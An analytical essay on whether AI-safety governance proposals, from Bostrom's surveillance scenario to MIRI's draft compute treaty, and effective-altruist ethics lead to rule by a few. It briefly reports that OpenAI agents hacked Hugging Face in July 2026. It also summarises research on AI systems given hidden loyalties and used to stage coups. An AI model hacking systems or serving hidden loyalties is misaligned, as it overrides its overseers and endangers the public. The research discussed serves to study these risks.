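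His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. If common materials had been enough, somebody would still have built a bomb even if governments had closed physics departments and confiscated glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

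The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that phrase for a world in which states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

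He doubted that people could avoid every black ball by restricting research or by changing human motives. That left extremely effective policing, to stop individuals before they act, and global governance, to restrain states. To show how far policing might go, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

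Bostrom neither recommended nor rejected surveillance or world government overall. He regarded the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

Bostrom argued that any general protection against cheap weapons of mass destruction would require mass surveillance. This goes further than some of his defenders admit. One of them, commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that he called mass surveillance necessary only for one kind of biological disaster. Bostrom also thought that governments might have to build the system before they could see the danger, and then leave it mostly unused. He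 recognised that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", but thought the risk might be worth taking.

His argument gives much less support for monitoring citizens to control AI. He wanted intensive policing for technologies that individuals can use cheaply. He mentioned AI mainly as a technology that could draw states or rival developers into a dangerous race, and his remedy for such races was global governance. He thought more domestic surveillance might even worsen conflicts between states.

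Bostrom thanked many people for their comments, including Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Helen Toner, but the research funding he acknowledged came from the European Research Council, a public body.

### What licensing would require

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to regulators and a way to enforce both. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They thought regulators might need powers to demand information, inspect sites and fine companies. Developers might also need a licence to release the most dangerous models, and perhaps another to train them. The authors thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

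*No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, presents the paper as a plan for a crackdown by people who think "total authoritarianism is necessary" and accuses them of openly asking for regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues neither planned a crackdown nor asked for regulatory capture. They warned that regulation can strengthen established companies and wanted regulators to actively resist this, for example by making officials wait before taking industry jobs.

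The post's narrower claims are more convincing. It concedes that the plan targets AI and hardware companies, not normal users. That is nearly true, although the paper suggests that developers of some risky models should check who their customers are. The post also warns that a government with power over AI companies could make them censor people. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear more reasonable.

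### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

A national licence can't stop a developer in another country. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a response to this problem in a March 2023 article for Time. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over time, with no exceptions for armies. He also wanted them to track every advanced graphics chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

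Yudkowsky proposed that states enforce an international agreement. He did not call for private violence, and he later stressed that he had not proposed a nuclear first strike. All law ultimately depends on force, but he would have used it against countries that had never agreed to the rules, and he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Whether this is justified depends on how likely extinction is and how much moral weight it deserves.

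### A draft treaty

Two later proposals turned the idea into legal text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed draft is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky does. These are its main powers:

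| Target | Rule | How governments would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors on site, with access to code and data |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared facility | Registers, cameras, inspectors, measurements of power use |
| Chip factories | Every new AI chip tracked until installation | Monitoring of factories, sales and transfers |
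| Research | No work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Interviews, job monitoring, auditors, whistleblowers |
| Countries building superintelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Intelligence agencies |

The ban would begin at the same level of computing as the lightest duties under RAAIA. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models. A French university wanting to train a mid-sized model would normally need written approval from both an American and a Chinese official.

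Those two countries would be the first members of the system's Executive Council, each with a veto, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets some real limits on force. Attacks must be proportionate and, except in an emergency, follow attempts at sanctions or diplomacy. The attacker must publicly explain its reasons, and may not annex territory or use the treaty as a pretext for regime change. Other provisions weaken these limits. The treaty would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review each attack, but it acts by consensus,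 so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a special inspection of its own data centres, though both could still gather their own intelligence.

The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a more worrying precedent, because it followed confident claims about weapons that Iraq no longer had. A hidden AI project could be even harder to confirm from abroad than a weapons factory.

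### Inspecting data centres or watching people?

People who favour such limits reply that this is arms control, and that arms control doesn't involve spying on citizens. They have a good case on chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own enough chips to have to declare them.

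Nuclear inspectors already do comparable work, and few people would say it amounts to a police state. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

The comparison fails for the ban on research because it targets people. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and monitor where they worked afterwards. Countries would have to prevent anyone from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited work. The number of people affected would depend on how broadly officials applied the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

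They want the ban to exempt medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses, and they accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Nuclear secrecy is their closest precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A similar rule for AI would cover a much larger field, and much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

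### Does control concentrate power?

The people Anderljung and colleagues thanked for feedback included Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models. Within days after their paper appeared, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power, and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

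If only licensed companies and governments can have the most powerful models, everyone else can use only what those organisations allow. This gap grows as AI becomes more powerful, so someone who expects AI to transform the world should be especially worried about who holds the licences. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, historically, the greatest risks of technology came from the people who controlled it.

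Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor proposed an alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that governments would struggle to keep powerful models in a few hands as costs fell, and that if governments succeeded, society would depend on a few companies whose failures could harm everyone. They preferred resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Email filters, for example, catch many fraudulent messages even though providers don't stop fraudsters from writing them. Defenders could likewise use AI to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers find them.

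Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks may always be easier than defence and that, even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a dangerous head start. Their main example is biological weapons. They are right that filtering email is a poor model for defending against a disease that could kill millions. But most measures that make society more resilient are worth having under any policy. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which governments can require without a licence system or a treaty.

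Howard's objection is stronger against licences than against a complete ban, which would bar every company and government from having superintelligence. A ban would still give two governments a say over every large cluster in the world. It would also leave existing models in use, including for surveillance.

### Could uncontrolled AI produce a dictatorship?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company learned to build a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI's staff doubt that anyone can yet build an obedient superintelligence, so they offer this argument to people who are more optimistic about that.

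Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published the most detailed work on this danger in April 2025. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that anyone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems replaced them, a leader might no longer need their consent. Developers could also give AI systems hidden loyalties that survived after an army or ministry adopted them. A small group with sole access to the best models could use them to plan a coup or build weapons.

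The paper comes from inside the movement. Will MacAskill works at Forethought, and Davidson used to work at Open Philanthropy. This weakens critics' claim that effective altruists don't care about tyranny. Forethought's researchers proposed that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful models. But they don't support every kind of control, and Davidson and Hadshar had argued against merging Western work on advanced AI into a single project, partly because it would concentrate power. Howard shares their fear that a few people will control AI, but they disagree about whether regulation makes this more likely.

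### How cheap will dangerous AI become?

Computing power is a useful thing to regulate only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. By their calculation, 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If that trend continued and the chips stayed the same, the time needed to train an equally capable model would fall quickly:

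| Years of further research | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would take, and 10²⁴ operations may be far too few. But starting from a higher figure only delays the problem, by about two years for each tenfold increase.

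This is why MIRI's researchers want to ban research as well as large training runs. Without the research ban, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would restrict thousands of scientists so that governments never have a reason to watch everyone else. If the research ban failed, they would have to choose between giving up the limit and moving towards Bostrom's Panopticon.

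A treaty could also come too late. Scher and colleagues designed theirs mainly to stop new training, and warned that once dangerous systems exist, governments would need more invasive controls over how people use them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already trained, so a limit on new training imposed that month would not have stopped them.

The critics' case also depends on how expensive dangerous AI is. If it stays expensive, governments can control it without watching ordinary people, so concentrated power is a more serious worry than mass surveillance, though high costs would concentrate power even without licences. If it becomes cheap, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments can't keep it in a few hands, and society will need the defences they recommend. But if cheap AI let one person cause a catastrophe that no defence could stop, it would be what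 Bostrom calls a black ball, and those defences would not be enough.

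## Does effective altruist ethics justify rule by a few?

Some critics would oppose limits on AI regardless of cost, because they distrust the ethics behind the proposals. They say effective altruists' moral reasoning leads to rule by a small group. Such reasoning can tempt people to override others, but it doesn't give anyone the right to do so. The critics make a stronger argument when they point out that the movement has little to restrain someone who gives in to that temptation.

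### The argument and who makes it

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can calculate which actions will lead to the best outcomes.
2. Extinction would be so bad that preventing it outweighs almost everything else.
3. A few people are better at these calculations than everyone else.
4. Those few may therefore override the rest.

Most critics emphasise one or two of these steps. The Economist's leader of October 2026, reprinted in Hindustan Times and translated in Infobae's *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026), concentrates on the first and last. It warns that anyone with a spreadsheet and grand claims about humanity's future is "one step away from anointing themself as a central planner", and says Lenin believed that intellectuals who had mastered Marxism understood workers' interests better than the workers did. The Economist fears that AI will bring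 effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it, though the magazine doesn't expect them to bring back the guillotine.

DataRepublican, the pseudonymous investigator who mapped the movement's funding, borrows the phrase "pretense of knowledge" from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to criticize people who thought they knew enough to direct a whole society. DataRepublican says effective altruists assign extinction a value of "negative infinity", and that by their reasoning any probability of it above zero justifies action and coercion is often acceptable.

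In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) calls the people who warn of AI disaster "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Lenin's vanguard was a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. In a post on X that Yáñez-Richards quotes, Sankar added that the old vanguard claimed to know the inevitable course of history, while the new one claims to know its probabilities.

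A writer on Reddit's philosophy forum made a subtler case, calling the danger a "despotism trap" and worrying less about dubious donors than about naivety. The writer argued that effective altruists began with ascetic habits, such as giving away much of their income, which limited what anyone could do with power. In this account, arguments about effectiveness weakened those habits, and the movement never built strong institutions to replace them.

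### How a tiny probability can outweigh thousands of lives

Suppose a donor can spend $100 million either on bednets, which save a life for about $5,500, or on a project that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. About 8 billion people are alive now, and if humanity lasts a million years at its present size, roughly 80 trillion more will live.

| Use of $100 million | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
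|---|---|---|
| Bednets | $100 million ÷ $5,500 | about 18,000 |
| The project, counting people alive now | 8 billion ÷ 1 billion | 8 |
| The project, counting future people | 80 trillion ÷ 1 billion | 80,000 |

Bednets are more than 2,000 times better than the project if the donor counts only people alive today. Counting future people equally makes the project over four times better than bednets, even though it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

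The same calculation could justify worse things than neglecting a malaria charity. An official who trusted it could let 50,000 people die to carry out the project and still report a net gain of 30,000 lives. Émile Torres, who used to defend longtermism in academic papers, argues in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* that the view could "justify" a wide range of extreme actions if people took it literally.

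The weak point is the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is one in a trillion, the project saves 80 expected lives and bednets are easily the better choice. If the project slightly increases the risk, for example by helping to start another AI company, the expected result is a loss. The Economist makes a similar objection about margins of error. It is a good reason not to act on sums like this one, which depend on a made-up number, but it doesn't show that the future has no value.

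Longtermists normally treat extinction as a very large but finite loss, not the "negative infinity" DataRepublican describes, so other considerations can still outweigh a small enough risk of it. If extinction were infinitely bad, a 50% risk and a one-in-a-trillion risk would both have an expected value of minus infinity. The first would be no worse than the second, and nobody could rank two ways of reducing the risk.

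DataRepublican goes further and says nobody can meaningfully calculate future value, but then predicts that the catastrophes activists warn about will never happen, which is a far more confident forecast than a 10% chance of disaster. One of DataRepublican's own examples also weakens the argument. It imagines risky virus research with a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu and a 1% chance of killing 10 million people. The research would cause 100,000 expected deaths, so by simple arithmetic it would be worthwhile if the flu would otherwise kill more than about 143,000. DataRepublican expects many conservatives to refuse anyway. They may be right to refuse, but they too would be basing their decision on a small chance of a very large disaster.

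### Most people who fear AI don't need the far future

Many AI safety advocates think the danger is both large and near. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for instance, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. At that level there is no need to count anyone who hasn't been born:

8 billion × 5% = 400 million expected deaths

8 billion × 10% = 800 million expected deaths

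A $100 million safety project would have to lower the risk by about one in 440,000 to do as much good as the same amount spent on bednets. If the risk is 5%, that is 1/22,000 of it. Nobody knows whether a given project would achieve even that, but governments make similar guesses when they prepare for pandemics or pay for missile defence.

These percentages are also judgements, and someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million will reject the conclusion. But that disagreement is about AI and has little to do with the value of future people. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* makes this point. It calls the popular versions of effective altruism and longtermism absurd but warns readers not to conclude that AI is therefore fine.

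The danger doesn't have to be extinction either. Singer cites Bill Gates's recent remark that AI could cause a billion deaths.

Leaving the far future out of the argument weakens the critics' case against the movement's ethics, but it doesn't remove the danger they describe. Someone who expects a one-in-ten chance of death within a decade has a stronger motive to ignore objections than someone who worries about the far future. Governments have often claimed emergency powers in response to much smaller threats.

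### What MacAskill and Ord say about ends and means

The movement's founders rejected the conclusion long before the White House took an interest in them. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord told readers who feared for humanity's future not to take irreversible actions on their own, and never to let high stakes tempt them to act without integrity. Will MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. He also thought it plausible that causing harm is wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint because it limits what people may do in pursuit of a goal, however good.

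MacAskill told Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that people often confuse effective altruism with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing. He also said that not all giving has to follow the movement's methods. People may, for example, give to a school out of gratitude. But he thinks anyone comfortably off in a rich country should also want to help strangers. This is a demanding view of what people owe, but it leaves the decision to them.

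Ord, MacAskill and the philosopher Krister Bykvist give another reason for restraint in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Roughly, people who don't know which moral theory is true should weight each theory by how likely they think it is. Someone who is 80% confident in utilitarianism but gives 20% to a theory that forbids coercing the innocent should reject a coercive plan with only slightly better results. But if the plan might protect 80 trillion people, the stakes under utilitarianism can be so large that the other 20% hardly matters. Moral uncertainty is therefore a weak protection in the cases that worry the critics, unless the person treats some rules as fixed.

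A strict longtermist calculation need not favour coercion either. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent tyranny, so a plan that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of such tyranny by two would increase existential risk overall. Even so, Bostrom took seriously the possibility that survival might require surveillance of everyone. People who accept the same definition can disagree widely about how much power is safe.

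The weakest step in the argument is the one from knowing best to having authority, and it would fail even if effective altruists could calculate perfectly. A doctor may know better than a patient which treatment will work, but the patient can still refuse it. The Economist credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and describing safety incidents years before they happened. That is a good reason to listen to them, but it does not give them the right to decide for others.

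### Did the rules restrain anyone?

They did not restrain Sam Bankman-Fried. Ord's book was two years old when FTX collapsed, and MacAskill had just published his.

Critics give two different accounts of Sam Bankman-Fried. According to New Humanist, his downfall showed the pitfalls of expected value, because he used illegal means that he thought the ends justified. But The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* says that after FTX failed, he admitted to a journalist that his talk of altruism had disguised a pursuit of wealth and power. The movement's ideas helped to cause the fraud if he was sincere, but only gave him a respectable cover if he was a cynic.

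Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried was sincere, at least about the reasoning. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified at his trial that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

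Someone can use expected value to choose between malaria charities and still refuse that game. Most effective altruists have never had the chance to steal $10 billion, so Bankman-Fried's crime can't show what their ethics usually leads to. Still, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism* was right that harm done in the name of the long term is no longer only a theoretical worry. The commenter also blamed Bankman-Fried for using his money to get friendly candidates into Congress and end the careers of better ones.

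In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the addresses of other AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI, and speculates that burning down a house might seem the lesser evil to someone who expects AI to kill everyone. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Nothing suggests that any organisation encouraged him, but an organisation's rules could not stop someone who was free to ignore them.

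The reason people give for a rule also affects how far others can rely on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander considered whether AI safety advocates should be more hostile to AI companies, and ruled out anything violent or illegal because it would destroy their support. He was surely right that it would, but a person who avoids violence only because it backfires has no reason to avoid it when it seems likely to work.

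A written norm gives other people a standard to enforce. Manifund's decision to hire Ellison led the Tarbell Center to return donations and met what Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) calls "considerable uproar", but Manifund hired her anyway. Customers stopped Bankman-Fried by demanding their money back, and prosecutors and a jury followed. None of them needed to know anything about his ethics, which supports the idea of the despotism trap. People who trust their own good intentions are likely to underrate outside checks.

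### Ngo on a community that seeks power

Richard Ngo, a sympathetic insider who then worked at OpenAI, made the most useful version of the charge in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, keeping research secret, and favoring people who worry about AI when giving out jobs and grants.

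Ngo thought the AI safety community sought more power than most advocacy groups do. Its members judge actions mainly by results, and power is useful for almost any result. They feel that time is short, and many believe the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. They also focus on recruiting elites who think alike. Ngo didn't accuse anyone of being selfish, and he accepted that nobody achieves much without some power.

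Sankar and DataRepublican claim to know what effective altruists secretly want, which DataRepublican says is power, but Ngo's argument doesn't depend on any such claim. An outsider can't easily tell people who gather power to save the world from people who simply like having it, because both will say the same things, so it is sensible for the public to judge a proposal partly by who would gain from it. Ngo expected this suspicion to produce a backlash, and he pointed to attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and the movement for open-source AI. He also expected the struggles to get worse as more people realised how much power control of AI would bring, and two years later the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism.

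He recommended putting more effort into legitimate work, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power, and caring more about whether officials were competent than whether they already feared AI. He later added what may be the post's best advice, suggesting that people make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates, instead of thinking it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well. People who think that, he wrote, will try to control others, because others might spoil the plan, and when this backfires they will worry more and seek still more control.

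Some readers pointed out that Ngo's own employer was seeking more power than any safety group, and thought he should have said so from the start. He added a disclosure and replied that everyone already knew that companies seek power. Others doubted his comparison with other movements, since he offered no measurements and environmentalists also want to reorganise society. Another objection was that people who ask a government to control AI don't gain that control themselves. This is a fair point if Congress holds the control, but a weaker one if it goes to an agency likely to hire its staff from the groups that proposed it.

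Will Aldred, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that the community also get better at winning power struggles. He admitted this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. His reply shows that the temptation Ngo described was real. Lukas Gloor suggested that people who don't take AI risk seriously probably lack some important kind of competence. Ngo answered that those who do take it seriously tend to lack a different kind, because a talent for abstract ideas rarely goes with a talent for fast-moving practical work.

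A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* called it "basically irrelevant". The reviewer thought that American politics polarises every prominent issue, and that AI safety would have become partisan however modestly its supporters behaved. The events of September 2026 fit that view as well as they fit Ngo's. But modesty still reduces the harm that advocates can do if they are wrong, even if it doesn't prevent attacks.

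### Alexander's defence of the record

Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on Astral Codex Ten in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He answered the critics by listing the movement's achievements. By his count, it had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, treated 25 million cases of parasitic disease, and persuaded farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. He estimated that it was saving around 50,000 lives a year, more than the United States would save by ending all gun violence, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11. He considered FTX and the trouble at OpenAI relatively minor in comparison.

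He also made fun of the critics for contradicting each other, since socialists call effective altruists hypercapitalists while Silicon Valley calls them authoritarian communists.

The lives saved are strong evidence that the movement does good, but they don't rebut a charge about power, since a dictatorship can also run excellent hospitals. Several of the AI items on Alexander's list are positions of power, including seats on OpenAI's board and a founding role at Anthropic. He counted these as achievements before anyone could know whether they had made AI safer, as Ngo's theory would predict.

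In the forum thread on Alexander (2023), the commenter elifland showed that the defence also fails for many of the movement's leaders. If only people alive today count, saving 200,000 lives is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should therefore care far more about whether the movement made AI safer or more dangerous than about its bednets. Alexander made little attempt to assess the movement's effect on AI risk.

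Alexander wrote that his first hundred priorities were to protect the "tiny precious cluster" of people who cared about strangers and to help it grow. He would then try to reduce its mistakes, as long as this didn't put the cluster at risk. The remark was affectionate, and he was defending friends during a bad month. But institutions that rank their own survival above correcting their errors are hard to hold to account, and churches and political parties with equally sincere members have done great harm by putting survival first.

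### Other people who claim to know best

Much of the charge applies to any group that claims expertise about an urgent danger. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and generals all tell the public that they see a danger others can't, and that people will die if action is delayed. DataRepublican treats some of these warnings as the work of would-be tyrants. But if the public refused to listen to experts who predict disaster, it would ignore true warnings along with false ones.

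The movement's opponents make claims of the same kind. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, tell people to "accelerate or die". An essay on Techdirt argues that they too show an authoritarian impulse, most clearly in Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, because they present progress as inevitable and put it above human dignity. Andreessen's claim that delaying AI causes deaths is also a calculation about the future, with large numbers that nobody can check. The argument that America must not slow down because China would win is another such calculation.

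Each side would impose its choice on other people. A ban on superintelligence would bind people who want it, and a company that built one would expose people to a risk they never agreed to. Sankar's comparison with a vanguard that forces its will on the public is also weakened by an Ipsos poll from March 2026, cited by Singer, in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down.

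Sankar, who helps run a company that sells AI software to the military, accused effective altruists of wanting to decide the future for everyone. In the same week, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Trump argued more plainly for rule by one person than MacAskill or Ord has in any of their writing for rule by a few.
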